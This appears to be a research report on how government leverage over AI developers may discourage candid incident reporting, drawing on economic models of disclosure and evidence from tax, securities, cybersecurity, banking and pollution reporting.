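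Suppose b is 0.1 and the official believes whatever number she reads. A developer with an incident of 0.7 would write 0.6 and get the response it wants. She knows this, so she can't trust the number. But she can believe a developer that chooses between only two words. If "minor" covers everything from 0 to 0.7 and "serious" covers the rest, she responds to "minor" with 0.35 and to "serious" with 0.85, the middle of each range. A developer with an incident of 0.8 wants a response of 0.7. It truthfully reports "serious" because 0.85 is a bit too strong for it, but 0.35 would be much too weak. Coarse words are credible because a developer can understate an incident only by moving it down a whole category, which would weaken the response more than the developer wants.

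The milder categories have to be wider because the developer is always tempted to understate. At the border between two categories, the developer must be indifferent between reporting one and the other, and with squared losses this makes each category 4b wider than the next more serious one. With N categories, the extra widths add up to 4b × (1 + 2 + ... + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. The categories have to fit between 0 and 1, so the maximum number of distinct messages is the largest N for which this total is less than 1.

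| Conflict of interest, b | Most messages possible | Ranges they cover | Typical error in the official's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.53, 0.53–0.87, 0.87–1 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.7, 0.7–1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | 0.29 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. At b = 0.25, two messages would require 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 to be less than 1, but it is exactly 1. The official then learns nothing from the developer's words, although their interests still overlap substantially. These are the best cases, and less informative outcomes are always possible, including one in which the developer writes boilerplate because the official ignores it, and the official ignores it because it is boilerplate.

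Greater state leverage probably increases b, but not automatically, because b measures disagreement about the right response rather than the size of the penalty. If a developer would withdraw a dangerous model anyway, an official's power to order the withdrawal creates little conflict. The conflict over Fable was large because Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model that officials wanted withdrawn. When the conflict is that large, an official has little reason to believe a company that reports "minor", even if the company is sincere.

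Vague reports increase the average loss for both the developer and the official, because her response fits the facts less well. Before an incident happens, both would therefore prefer an arrangement with more precise reporting. The developer is tempted to understate only when it has a particular incident to describe.

### When hiding is cheaper than reporting

Incident reporting laws also set penalties for keeping quiet. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when such penalties lead people to report their own violations. In the model, an authority examines people at random with probability p. A violator who reports pays a sanction r and escapes examination, while one who hides the violation pays a larger sanction s if examined. The model assumes that people know what they have done, that examinations are accurate, and that people care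 only about the sanction they would pay on average. Under these assumptions, a violator reports if r is no more than p × s.

If the sanction is 1 for reporting and 10 for hiding, and the probability of detection is 0.2, the expected sanction for hiding is 2, so the company reports. The authority could raise the sanction for reporting to 2 and still get the report, and Kaplow and Shavell recommend that it do so. The expected sanction for a violation is then the same as it would be without a reporting scheme, so leniency does not encourage more violations, and the authority saves the expense of examining people who have confessed. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

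The sanctions are the only penalties in this model, and state leverage would add another. Suppose the company loses a further 3 whenever the state learns of the event, whether from a report or an examination, because it loses a contract or has to accept a new licence condition.

| | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions only | 1 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
| With a leverage cost of 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.2 × (10 + 3) = 2.6 |

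The company now stays silent. It faces the same leverage whether it reports the event or is caught hiding it, but if it hides the event, it escapes detection four times out of five. Reporting becomes worthwhile again only if the detection probability exceeds 4/13, or about 0.31, compared with 0.1 without leverage.

Forgiving the sanction for companies that report would not solve the problem, because reporting would still cost 3, against 2.6 for hiding. The state could instead raise the penalty for hiding from 10 to 17, or reduce the leverage cost from 3 to 1.25. It could also keep the leverage cost at 3 for companies that report and raise it to 10 for those it catches hiding something, which would raise the average cost of hiding to 4. That would work only if companies believed that officials would treat them better for reporting, and the leniency that officials reportedly discussed in November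 may not extend to contracts or export licences.

By the same arithmetic, California's maximum fine of $1 million gives developers little reason to report. The state imposes no sanction for reporting an incident. If a large developer thinks it has an even chance of being caught and faces one such fine, silence is cheaper once it expects a report to cost it more than $1 million through government leverage. With a 90% chance of detection, that threshold rises to only $9 million. A developer that remembers what the June export controls cost Anthropic would need a stronger reason than the fine to file, such as expecting officials to react far more harshly if they discovered a cover-up.

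Kaplow and Shavell list several reasons why people fail to report in practice. The penalty may not be reduced enough for those who report, people may underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, and some do not realise that they have done anything wrong. Others know they are unlikely to be caught. This last reason fits AI developers rather well, since a company knows much better than any official whether outsiders could have seen an incident, and can report only the visible ones.

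Leverage also gives companies more reason to prevent incidents. In the example, the company's loss from an incident rises from 1 to 2.6, even though the company hides the incident. The state receives fewer reports, but there may also be fewer incidents, and counting reports alone cannot separate the effect of concealment from that of prevention.

### Why a developer might not test

A company that doesn't look for flaws has none to hide, and disclosure rules partly determine whether it looks. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) found that these rules can have the opposite of the effect a legislator would want. In its model, a seller may fail to test and disclose when disclosure is mandatory, but not when it is voluntary.

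The paradox comes from how buyers interpret a seller's silence. If disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested its product and got a bad result. The seller cannot prove that it hasn't tested, so it may as well test and publish. If the law requires sellers to disclose any result they have, buyers who trust the law conclude that a silent seller has not tested, so sellers can credibly claim ignorance.

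Polinsky and Shavell add a cost of testing that varies from developer to developer. In the example where flaws range from 0 to 100, if disclosure is voluntary and a quarter of developers do not test, the official treats silence as a 67. A developer that tests can publish a result below 67 and hide anything above it, so the result never worsens its position and improves it by about 22 points on average. The quarter that do not test are those for which a test would cost more than that. If disclosure is mandatory, the official treats an untested model as a 50. A developer that tests must publish whatever it finds, which is also 50 on average, so it gains nothing on average from paying for the test.

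This example leaves out the ways a company can use the result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the company can at least adjust its price, so testing keeps some value when disclosure is mandatory, though less than when it is voluntary. An AI developer also needs to know whether its product works and would rather find a serious flaw before its customers do. The incentive not to test should therefore be strongest for dangers that rarely show up in ordinary use.

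Polinsky and Shavell find that society can still be better off under either mandatory or voluntary disclosure. A mandatory rule reveals the bad results companies have, while a voluntary one leads companies to test more and so publish more good results. They note that if a government could perfectly control how much companies test, it should also require disclosure. In practice, regulators don't know enough to control testing that well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.

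California's law has the same weakness, because a large developer itself writes the framework that sets how much it must test.

Polinsky and Shavell consider companies that lose sales when bad news comes out, while Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000) deals with companies that risk fines. It begins with the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. When Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have known about otherwise.

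In their model, a company does not know how much harm it is causing until it pays for an investigation. The investigation leaves records, which make the regulator more likely to find out. Suppose a company's operations cause 100 of harm, and the regulator will discover this with a probability of 0.5 if the company has investigated and 0.2 if it has not. If the fine is 200, a company that has investigated faces an expected penalty of 100, equal to the harm. If repairs cost 60, it will make them, which is best for society.

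But the company first has to decide whether to investigate. If it does, it pays 60 for repairs plus the cost of the investigation. If it does not, it faces a 0.2 chance of a 200 fine, which is an expected fine of 40. So it does not investigate, and a harm of 100 continues that repairs costing 60 would have prevented. The incentive not to investigate is stronger when repairs cost more than the harm, say 150. The company would leave such a problem alone even if it found it, so investigating would only increase its expected fine from 40 to 100.

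Raising the fine for everyone does not fully fix this. With a fine of 500, a company that had not investigated would face an expected penalty of 100, but one that had investigated would face 250 for the same harm. The company that had investigated would pay for repairs that cost more than the harm they prevented, and a company would have more to lose from discovering a problem it could not afford to repair. A government might accept some excessive repairs for the most dangerous AI failures, but not the extra reason to avoid looking for problems.

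Pfaff and Sanchirico instead propose higher fines for companies that did not investigate. If the fine is 200 for companies that investigated and 500 for those that did not, the expected penalty is 100 either way, so a company will investigate whenever doing so costs less than the 40 it saves by making the repairs. It gets the lower fine for investigating, whether or not it discloses or repairs what it finds. Regulators often cannot see how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest they could judge by how the violation came to light, whether the company disclosed it, and what the company did to correct it.

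The proposal is harder to apply to state leverage. A legislature can write two fines into a statute, but export controls and purchasing decisions have no fixed schedule of penalties, so a developer cannot be sure that an honest investigation will earn it a lighter penalty.

### Predictions that evidence can test

These models treat a company as one calculating mind, whereas a real developer has engineers who want to warn people and lawyers who want to see the draft. Still, they make predictions that one can check against industries with a longer record of reporting:

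- Companies should report more when inspectors, whistleblowers or competitors become more likely to expose an event. Missing and late reports should mostly concern events that only the company could see.
- An amnesty from fines should work well where fines are the main worry and poorly where companies fear for their contracts or licences.
- A company should describe the same event more vaguely to an authority that can punish it than to one that cannot. If both accounts are equally bland, habit or fear of private lawsuits is a better explanation than state leverage.
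- A new duty to disclose results should reduce optional testing, particularly for problems that would be expensive to fix. Penalties for failing to test should reverse this.
- If unravelling works, a company that everyone knows to have the data should suffer about as much for withholding it as for publishing bad results.
- Heavier penalties for silence should produce more reports, though not always better ones, because companies can protect themselves by reporting trivial events too, a problem familiar to banking authorities.

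If reports fall after a government gains new powers, companies may be hiding problems, as the first of these models predicts, or safety may have improved. To tell these apart, researchers need a source on the same events that does not depend on what the company chose to file, such as hospital records, pollution monitors or a competitor's tests.

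## Do companies shade what they tell tax and securities authorities?

In 2010 the US Internal Revenue Service began requiring large companies to list tax claims that they thought might fail. On average, those companies then reported less uncertainty about their tax claims in their accounts but kept claiming the same tax benefits. This is probably the closest evidence there is on how companies change their own assessments once the government can see them. The evidence from securities law is more mixed, because fear of being sued for withholding information can make companies disclose more.

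### Listing doubtful claims for the IRS

Companies often claim a deduction or credit that they might lose if the tax authority challenged it. Since 2007, American accounting rules have required them to record a reserve for such claims in their published accounts. If a company saves $10 million with a deduction that would probably fail in a dispute, it must reserve the whole $10 million, and it may not assume that the authority will overlook the claim. The reserve therefore reflects the company's opinion of how weak its claims are. But companies publish one total for all countries, so the IRS could not tell which claims the total covered, or whether they were American claims.

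Schedule UTP (for "uncertain tax position") is a confidential form that companies attach to their tax returns. From 2010, companies with at least $100 million in assets had to use it to describe each federal tax claim for which they held a reserve. They usually did not have to list a claim without a reserve unless they expected to go to court over it. California's quarterly summaries are limited in a similar way, since they cover only the assessments that a developer has made.

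In *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, Towery (2017) compared companies' public accounts with their confidential tax returns. After the schedule began, companies reported lower tax reserves but did not claim fewer tax benefits. The reduction was concentrated among multinationals and companies that previously held larger reserves.

*Tax Uncertainty and Corporation Compliance* (Rupert, Towery and Duxbury 2014), a set of conference slides, gives figures from an earlier version of this work. That version covered 5,121 company-years from 2007 to 2011 and compared larger companies with ones too small to file the schedule. Before 2010, the larger companies added more to their reserves each year than the smaller ones did, after allowing for other differences between them. About 95% of that gap disappeared once the schedule began, though the margin of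 error is wide. The larger companies' federal tax payments fell relative to those of the smaller companies, whereas they should have risen if the larger companies had given up their doubtful claims.

Matt Smith, a Treasury official who commented on the work at the conference, asked whether companies had become more aggressive or whether the tax measure had changed for mechanical reasons. He also suggested comparing companies just above and just below the $100 million threshold, because they would be more alike. But a separate study, *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?*, found much the same pattern between 2008 and 2013. Companies reported lower uncertain tax benefits, and their cash tax rate did not change.

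In the 2014 figures, companies that the IRS audited continually cut their additions to reserves by about three-quarters more than other companies, though the difference was only marginally significant. Towery, in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures of Tax Uncertainty*, an earlier summary, reasons that examiners were most likely to follow up on what these companies disclosed. This result counts against the simple theory that companies report more when an inspector is likely to find the problem anyway. Perhaps the companies thought that even an auditor who was always examining them could miss a claim if nobody pointed it out.

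### Were companies hiding doubts or correcting them?

Companies can lower their reserves without becoming less honest. Manlove (2025), in *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves*, cites earlier evidence that reserves were too high. Before the schedule, only 24 to 48% of reserved money eventually went to settlements with tax authorities. Manlove found that this share rose by 21 to 28% of its average after the schedule began, with no sign that companies had started to reserve too little. A doctoral dissertation, *Do Private Tax Disclosures Affect the Quality of Public Financial Reporting?*, also found that reserves became more accurate.

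On this account, companies became more careful because they expected closer scrutiny from the new reader. They gathered better evidence for their claims, had less reason to doubt them, and removed padding from their reserves.

Both accounts may be right about different companies. Manlove found the improvement mainly in multinationals and in companies that the IRS was less likely to audit, whereas the largest cuts in the 2014 figures came from companies under continual audit. Still, the companies changed the doubts they recorded without changing their claims, and the IRS could not tell from a missing entry whether a company had resolved a doubt or stopped recording it. A state office would have the same trouble if an AI developer lowered a risk rating from "moderate" to "low" soon after it had to start submitting summaries.

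### What the IRS got for its trouble

The form that companies feared turned out not to be very informative. *The Uncertain Tax Position Statement Does Not Contain Sufficient Information* (2018), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), explains why. The IRS's first draft would have required companies to state the reserve for each claim, the most tax they could owe on it, and why they were unsure. Companies and their advisers objected, partly on grounds of legal privilege, and the IRS dropped all three requirements. Instead, it asked companies to rank the claims by size and describe each in a few sentences. It also told examiners not to ask companies why they considered a claim uncertain.

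For the 2015 tax year, the IRS checked about 6,100 descriptions. It rated 92% as compliant, but 68% as only minimally compliant, meaning that they met the instructions but didn't follow the IRS's published examples. *Schedule UTP guidance for preparing concise descriptions* contains those examples, along with some invented bad ones, such as "This is an issue that we know is subject to IRS scrutiny." The inspector general's staff interviewed 21 employees, and 20 said the descriptions were too general to identify an issue without other documents. The staff also looked at 45 listed claims that examiners had investigated. The examiners said they would have picked 36 of them without the schedule.

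Companies listed few uncertain tax positions on Schedule UTP. According to Strategic Finance's *Reactions to Schedule UTP*, about half of the companies that filed the schedule listed only one, and the rest listed two on average. The article calls this surprising, since companies hold reserves worth 1 to 2% of their total assets.

Fear was probably not the only cause. The IRS had asked for short descriptions, companies faced no penalty for failing to file the schedule, and a company that wrote a poor description received a letter that required no action. In about half of the responses to an internal survey, examiners said the schedule had helped them identify or prioritise issues. But to reassure companies, the IRS had left out the questions they least wanted to answer, and those answers would have been the most useful.

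### When investors' documents reach the government

Companies also have to consider what officials can learn from documents written for investors, which the IRS does read. *Double trouble?* (2023) shows that the agency is more likely to obtain a filing that corrects a company's past accounts than any of the company's other filings, and obtains it sooner.

Ehinger, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *IRS Enforcement and Voluntary Tax Disclosure*, studied what managers chose to say about tax in quarterly earnings announcements and calls with analysts. Managers volunteered less where IRS enforcement was stronger. The relationship was concentrated among companies that avoided a lot of tax, as one would expect if managers were worried about the tax authority. A lack of things to say about tax would not easily explain this pattern, because these companies had the most to explain.

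Bozanic, Hoopes and colleagues (2017), in *IRS Attention*, studied records of IRS computers downloading annual reports from the public database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 2004 and 2014. Downloads rose after companies began to publish their tax reserves, and fell after companies began giving the IRS similar information confidentially on Schedule UTP. Companies then wrote more about tax in their public reports and changed what they wrote. Bozanic and colleagues conclude that public disclosure now did companies less harm, because it gave the IRS less new information.

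The result suggests that what a company tells the public depends partly on what the government already knows, although a longer tax note is not always more candid and a download does not prove that an examiner used the report. If AI developers behave the same way, confidential reports to a state might make their system cards slightly more open, at least about matters those reports cover.

### Profits that looked too good

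Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and petrol prices rose quickly. Oil companies expected large profits just as the public was getting angry about prices, and they had to worry that politicians might respond with measures such as windfall taxes or price controls.

Han and Wang (1998), in *Political costs and earnings management of oil companies*, studied accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or expenses before or after the cash changes hands. Managers have some discretion over these entries. Oil companies that stood to profit from the 1990 Persian Gulf crisis used accruals to reduce their reported quarterly earnings. They also released good earnings news late, though companies usually release it early.

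Managers might also have held back profits for a leaner quarter, as companies do in calmer times too. That would explain the accruals more easily than the delay. The episode involved only a risk that politicians would act on a number in the news, with no new duty to report and no particular investigation.

The oil companies understated a success. The equivalent for an AI developer would be describing a model as less capable than it is. Developers have commercial reasons to overstate what a model can do, but after the export controls of June 2026 they also had a political reason to understate it.

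### Being sued for silence

Researchers can study the fear of being punished in court because judges and legislators have several times made private lawsuits harder to bring against some companies but not others. The results conflict, seemingly because different kinds of suits punish different things.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, made it harder for investors to bring fraud suits when it ruled in a case against the computer company Silicon Graphics. *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) explains that the decision raised the standard investors had to meet in their first court papers, and that a Supreme Court ruling in 2007 effectively reversed the change.

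*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin and colleagues, 2019) used this ruling and two other legal events to compare how many voluntary earnings forecasts were published by affected companies and by similar companies elsewhere. Companies published fewer forecasts when they expected a lower risk of lawsuits and more when they expected a higher risk. The effect was concentrated in forecasts of bad news. According to CFO Dive, companies in the Ninth Circuit had been as likely as others to issue at least one forecast a year, but became 6% less likely after the ruling. Three years later they were issuing an average of 2.5 forecasts a year, compared with 3.5 elsewhere. *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* (Dong and Zhang, 2019) found that the quality of voluntary disclosure also rose and fell with the risk of lawsuits.

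A later ruling had a similar effect on foreign companies. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court stopped people who had bought shares outside the United States from suing under the main American securities fraud law. This reduced the potential damages for foreign companies with shares listed both in the United States and abroad. *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (Naughton et al., 2019) found that these companies then disclosed less.

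In these fraud suits, investors claim they paid too much for their shares because the company had misled them. Suppose a company learns of a problem that makes its shares worth $5 less than the market price, and investors buy a million shares a month. If the company discloses the problem after one month, the buyers have overpaid by $5 million. After five months, they have overpaid by $25 million. American law does not usually treat pure silence as fraud, but silence can leave an earlier statement misleading, and then each month of it adds to the damages. National Law Review (2019) presents this argument for disclosing early and the opposing argument that a voluntary statement gives investors something to sue over. In the studies of the 1999 and 2010 rulings, the risk of growing damages mattered more.

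*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) found the reverse for derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors on the company's behalf for running it badly. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 American states made these suits harder by requiring shareholders to ask the board to act first, which boards usually refuse to do. Companies covered by these laws then issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary reports of events, and wrote longer discussions of their results.

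A shareholder who brings a derivative suit challenges the directors' conduct, whether or not they disclosed it. Disclosure does little to reduce the damages and may give shareholders evidence, so directors who fear such a suit have a reason to say less.

The same distinction applies to governments. A fine for late reporting is like an investor's fraud suit, because a company can avoid it by coming forward. An export control imposed because a model is dangerous is more like a derivative suit, because it responds to the danger itself, which a candid report helps to establish.

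### Do frightened companies write worse?

Lawsuits affect the wording of disclosures as well as their number. Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, in *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures*, found that companies in the Ninth Circuit wrote noticeably more readable filings after a ruling there reduced their legal risk. In *Bogging Down Investors*, a study of the 1999 ruling, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019) also treat unreadable reports as an unintended consequence of litigation risk. Together with the work on forecasts, this means that less fear of investors' lawsuits led companies to give fewer warnings but write more clearly.

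In *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), however, Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard found that companies more likely to be sued listed more risks in their annual reports, revised the wording of that list more from year to year, and used more readable language in it. The difference was largest before 2005, when the list was voluntary.

The reason is probably a safe harbor in a 1995 law, which lets a company defend a forecast that turns out to be wrong if the forecast came with "meaningful" cautionary statements. Courts have said that boilerplate does not count, so companies with more to fear from lawsuits had more to gain from a specific warning. Companies mostly get no such protection for being clear in the rest of the annual report.

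The SEC made the list of risks compulsory in 2005. Companies at low risk of being sued improved their lists, and the gap between the groups narrowed. But the lists from high-risk companies no longer gave investors significantly more information about how risky those companies were. This evidence is weaker than the court rulings because it compares companies that differ in many ways. Still, companies seem to have written the most informative lists when doing so was voluntary and being specific gave them legal protection.

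### Cyberattacks

A company that discovers hackers in its systems must decide for itself whether the breach is serious enough to report, much as an AI developer must after an incident.

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosed attack and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack came to light. Amir and colleagues infer that managers disclose milder attacks and withhold more severe ones. They estimate that managers disclose when investors already think there is about a 40% chance that an attack has happened.

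Part of the larger fall may be punishment for the secrecy itself, which would make the withheld attacks look worse than they were. But attacks nobody uncovered are missing from the data. The pattern fits the models in which someone with bad news can pass for someone with nothing to report. It does not show whom the managers feared, since customers, investors and regulators would all have reacted.

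The SEC's own cases show what minimising looks like on the page. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, which let them into the systems of some of its customers. On 22 October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described related breaches:

- Unisys paid $4 million. It had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when it knew of two intrusions in which hackers had taken gigabytes of data.
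- Avaya paid $1 million. It had said that the hackers accessed a limited number of emails, but it knew that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage.
- Check Point paid $995,000 for describing its risk in generic terms when it knew of an intrusion.
- Mimecast paid $990,000. It had not said what kind of computer code the hackers took or how many encrypted passwords and other credentials they had accessed.

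None of the four admitted or denied the findings. Avaya's sentence illustrates how a company can mislead with an accurate but incomplete statement.

The case against SolarWinds itself ended differently. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Much of its evidence came from presentations and messages in which Brown and his colleagues had described serious weaknesses in the company's security. In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about the company's first report of the attack. SolarWinds had filed that report within days of learning of the attack, and he found that it conveyed how serious the attack was, even though it left out some earlier warning signs. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a statement on the company's website had misrepresented the company's security. In November 2025 the SEC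 dropped that claim, and said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

The ruling could reassure companies somewhat, because the judge did not expect a complete account within days. But Brown spent two years as a defendant, and the SEC used his staff's frank descriptions of their own weaknesses against the company. Other security chiefs may well have decided to put less in writing, or to have lawyers commission any investigation of a breach. The public filing held up in court, so the greater risk was probably to candor in internal notes, which any good report depends on.

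### Too many reports

Companies can also protect themselves by reporting too much. American banks must send the Treasury a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. A bank in doubt is safest filing a report, because it may face a large fine if it misses a launderer but pays nothing if it reports an innocent customer, and the law bars that customer from suing it over the report.

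*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) models how large fines can make banks' reports less useful. In the model, a bank watches transactions and has some idea of how suspicious each one is, while the government can investigate only some of them. Suppose a bank sees 1,000 odd transactions, of which 10 are criminal. With a moderate fine for missing one, it reports the 50 most suspicious, which include 8 of the 10. Investigators with time for 50 cases catch all 8. If the fine is so large that the bank reports all 1,000, the government can no longer tell which ones the bank finds most suspicious. Investigators then have to choose almost at random, and their 50 cases will include, on average, half a criminal transaction.

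Takáts noted that in the United States after 2001, fines and filings both rose but prosecutions for money laundering did not keep pace. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that a median of about 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because the banks would like to file less and investigators can search old reports without contacting the bank.

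Something similar happened with cyberattacks after the SEC's four-day deadline for reporting material ones took effect at the end of 2023. Some companies reported attacks they considered immaterial, or had not yet assessed, in the section of the form meant for material ones. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that handles company filings, asked companies to report these under a different heading so that investors could recognise the material ones. When the SEC announced its four settlements that October, two of its five commissioners objected and warned that companies afraid of being second-guessed would fill their reports with immaterial events.

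AI developers are less likely than banks to flood a regulator with reports of separate incidents, because developers report on their own failures and each report gives officials one more thing to ask about. A bank reports on its customers, so an extra report does not expose the bank itself. But developers may well pad the reports they do file, or report many harmless events to make a serious one look routine.

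### Fear of the state and fear of plaintiffs

The Schedule UTP finding is the easiest of these to attribute to the state. The schedule is confidential, so it gave new information to the tax authority but not to investors or their lawyers. The oil companies' caution in 1990 also suggests a political motive, because investors seldom sue a company for reporting too little profit. The rulings of 1999 and 2010 changed only what private plaintiffs could do and left the SEC's powers to bring cases intact, so the studies of those rulings provide little evidence about fear of regulators.

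The cyberattack evidence could reflect several fears, but fear of the SEC is an unlikely reason to play down a breach. The SEC usually punishes companies for misleading investors about a hack, not for being hacked, so a company worried mainly about the SEC should give a fuller account. Unisys and the others were more likely worried about how customers and shareholders would react.

The IRS is different because it can collect money based on what a company reveals. A company that discloses a weak tax claim may have to pay the tax, even if it described the claim promptly and plainly. In these fields, the chilling effect appears where an authority can act on the underlying fact, and is weak or reversed where the penalty is for concealing that fact.

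When enforcing SB 53's reporting duty, California's attorney general is in much the same position as the SEC. The Commerce Department is more like the IRS because it can restrict a model based on what the model can do. A developer filing with California has to consider both, because the state may forward the report to federal officials.

Plaintiffs can read a system card the day it is published, and during a lawsuit they may be able to obtain the developer's copy of a confidential incident report. If a developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has filed to do, investors can also sue it for leaving a reassuring statement uncorrected. For these developers, fear of being sued may encourage earlier disclosure of bad news while fear of the government discourages it.

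## Do polluters report accurately to agencies that can fine them?

Outsiders can often check what a company reports about its pollution, unlike its tax reserve, which is a matter of opinion. They can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney, or the air nearby, and compare the result with what the factory reported. These comparisons often show that polluters emit more than they report. Some also help to show whether polluters misreport because they fear a penalty or because nobody checks.

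### Reported releases and measured air

Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report their annual releases of each listed toxic chemical to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the air emissions in the inventory with chemical concentrations measured at EPA monitors. Plants reported large drops in emissions, but the measured concentrations did not always fall by similar amounts.

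The mismatch does not prove that anyone lied, because a monitor also picks up chemicals from traffic and from plants that do not have to report, and the wind affects its readings. Plants also often calculate their releases instead of measuring them. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe one method in which a plant subtracts the amount of a chemical in its finished product from the amount it bought. If a plant buys 1,000 tonnes of a solvent and 990 tonnes end up in the product, it releases 10 tonnes. If it overestimates the amount in the product by 5 tonnes, or about half a percent, it will report only half of what it released.

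De Marchi and Hamilton also used a test based only on the first digit of each number. In many natural data sets, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. If the monitor readings for a chemical show this kind of decline, the reported releases should show it too. People who make numbers up tend to use the high digits too often. A regulator can use the test to choose which reports to examine, but not to determine whether a plant guessed, rounded or cheated.

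Fear of fines is a poor explanation for false figures in this inventory. The reporting law sets no limit on releases, so a plant can report a large release without breaking the law, but it breaks the law if it fails to report. A plant that understates its releases is more likely to be worried about its neighbours, its investors, or a regulator who enforces some other law. Some plants may not know they have to report. When Minnesota searched for companies that had failed to report, it found many, but most were small polluters that hardly affected the totals.

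EPA staff check some reports by calling the facilities that report the largest releases and those with the largest increases or decreases since the previous year, according to EPA's *TRI Data Quality*. A plant that wants to avoid a call therefore has a reason to report roughly what it reported the year before.

### The same form, with and without an inspector

Norway's environmental agency asked two randomly chosen groups of companies the same questions, and sent an inspector to only one group. Telle, who helped design the experiment, analysed its results in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (2012). A journal published the final version in 2013.

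The agency drew the companies from a list of about 2,000 that imported toys, electronics, building products and other goods from Asia. It was worried about hazardous substances in the goods. Between 2008 and 2010 it made 534 checks. In 114 of them, an official visited the company and filled in the form. In the other 420, the company filled in the form itself and posted it back. An official at the agency then read each form and recorded whether it showed a violation.

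The forms showed violations at 54% of the companies that had a visit and at 30% of those that reported on themselves. Because the agency chose the groups at random, the true violation rate should have been about the same in both.

Telle calls this evasion, but acknowledges that ignorance may explain some of it. An importer may not know what is in a plastic toy, and an inspector may recognise a problem that the importer would miss. The form also asked about things other than measurable quantities, such as the company's knowledge of the rules and how it handled waste. The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so it is unclear whether companies left out the worst ones. Almost a third of the self-reporting companies did give answers that showed a violation.

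These companies had little reason to fear a heavy fine for a first violation. The agency normally begins with a warning letter and punishes only companies that do not respond. It also wrote to some companies in advance to say that it would carry out many more checks. Violations then turned up at 41% of the companies it had written to and 33% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, a higher probability of detection has no effect if the sanction for a first detection is close to zero. Telle points out that companies under such a policy gain by staying ignorant of the rules and cooperating once caught.

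Checks had more effect than the announcement. Among companies the agency had not checked the year before, 41% were in violation. The rate was 12 percentage points lower for companies that had filled in their own form the previous year, and 28 points lower for those that had received a visit.

### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution control board. The board can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and it uses these powers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that about one in ten of the plants studied had lost a utility connection in the year before the study began.

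Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to change the rules for half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they chose at random. To find out how accurate the auditors were under the usual rules, they sent technicians from engineering colleges to repeat some of the measurements at the other plants. The results for particulates, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, were especially bad:

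| Particulates at plants under the usual rules | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

The auditors reported most plants as just under the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. They did this even for some very clean plants, and fear of the regulator can't explain making a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a plausible number than to measure a low one. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the measurements for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

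For the other half of the plants, the researchers assigned each auditor at random and paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, so the least accurate auditors got 35,000 rupees and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from more honest people taking the work. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while repeat measurements put only 14% there.

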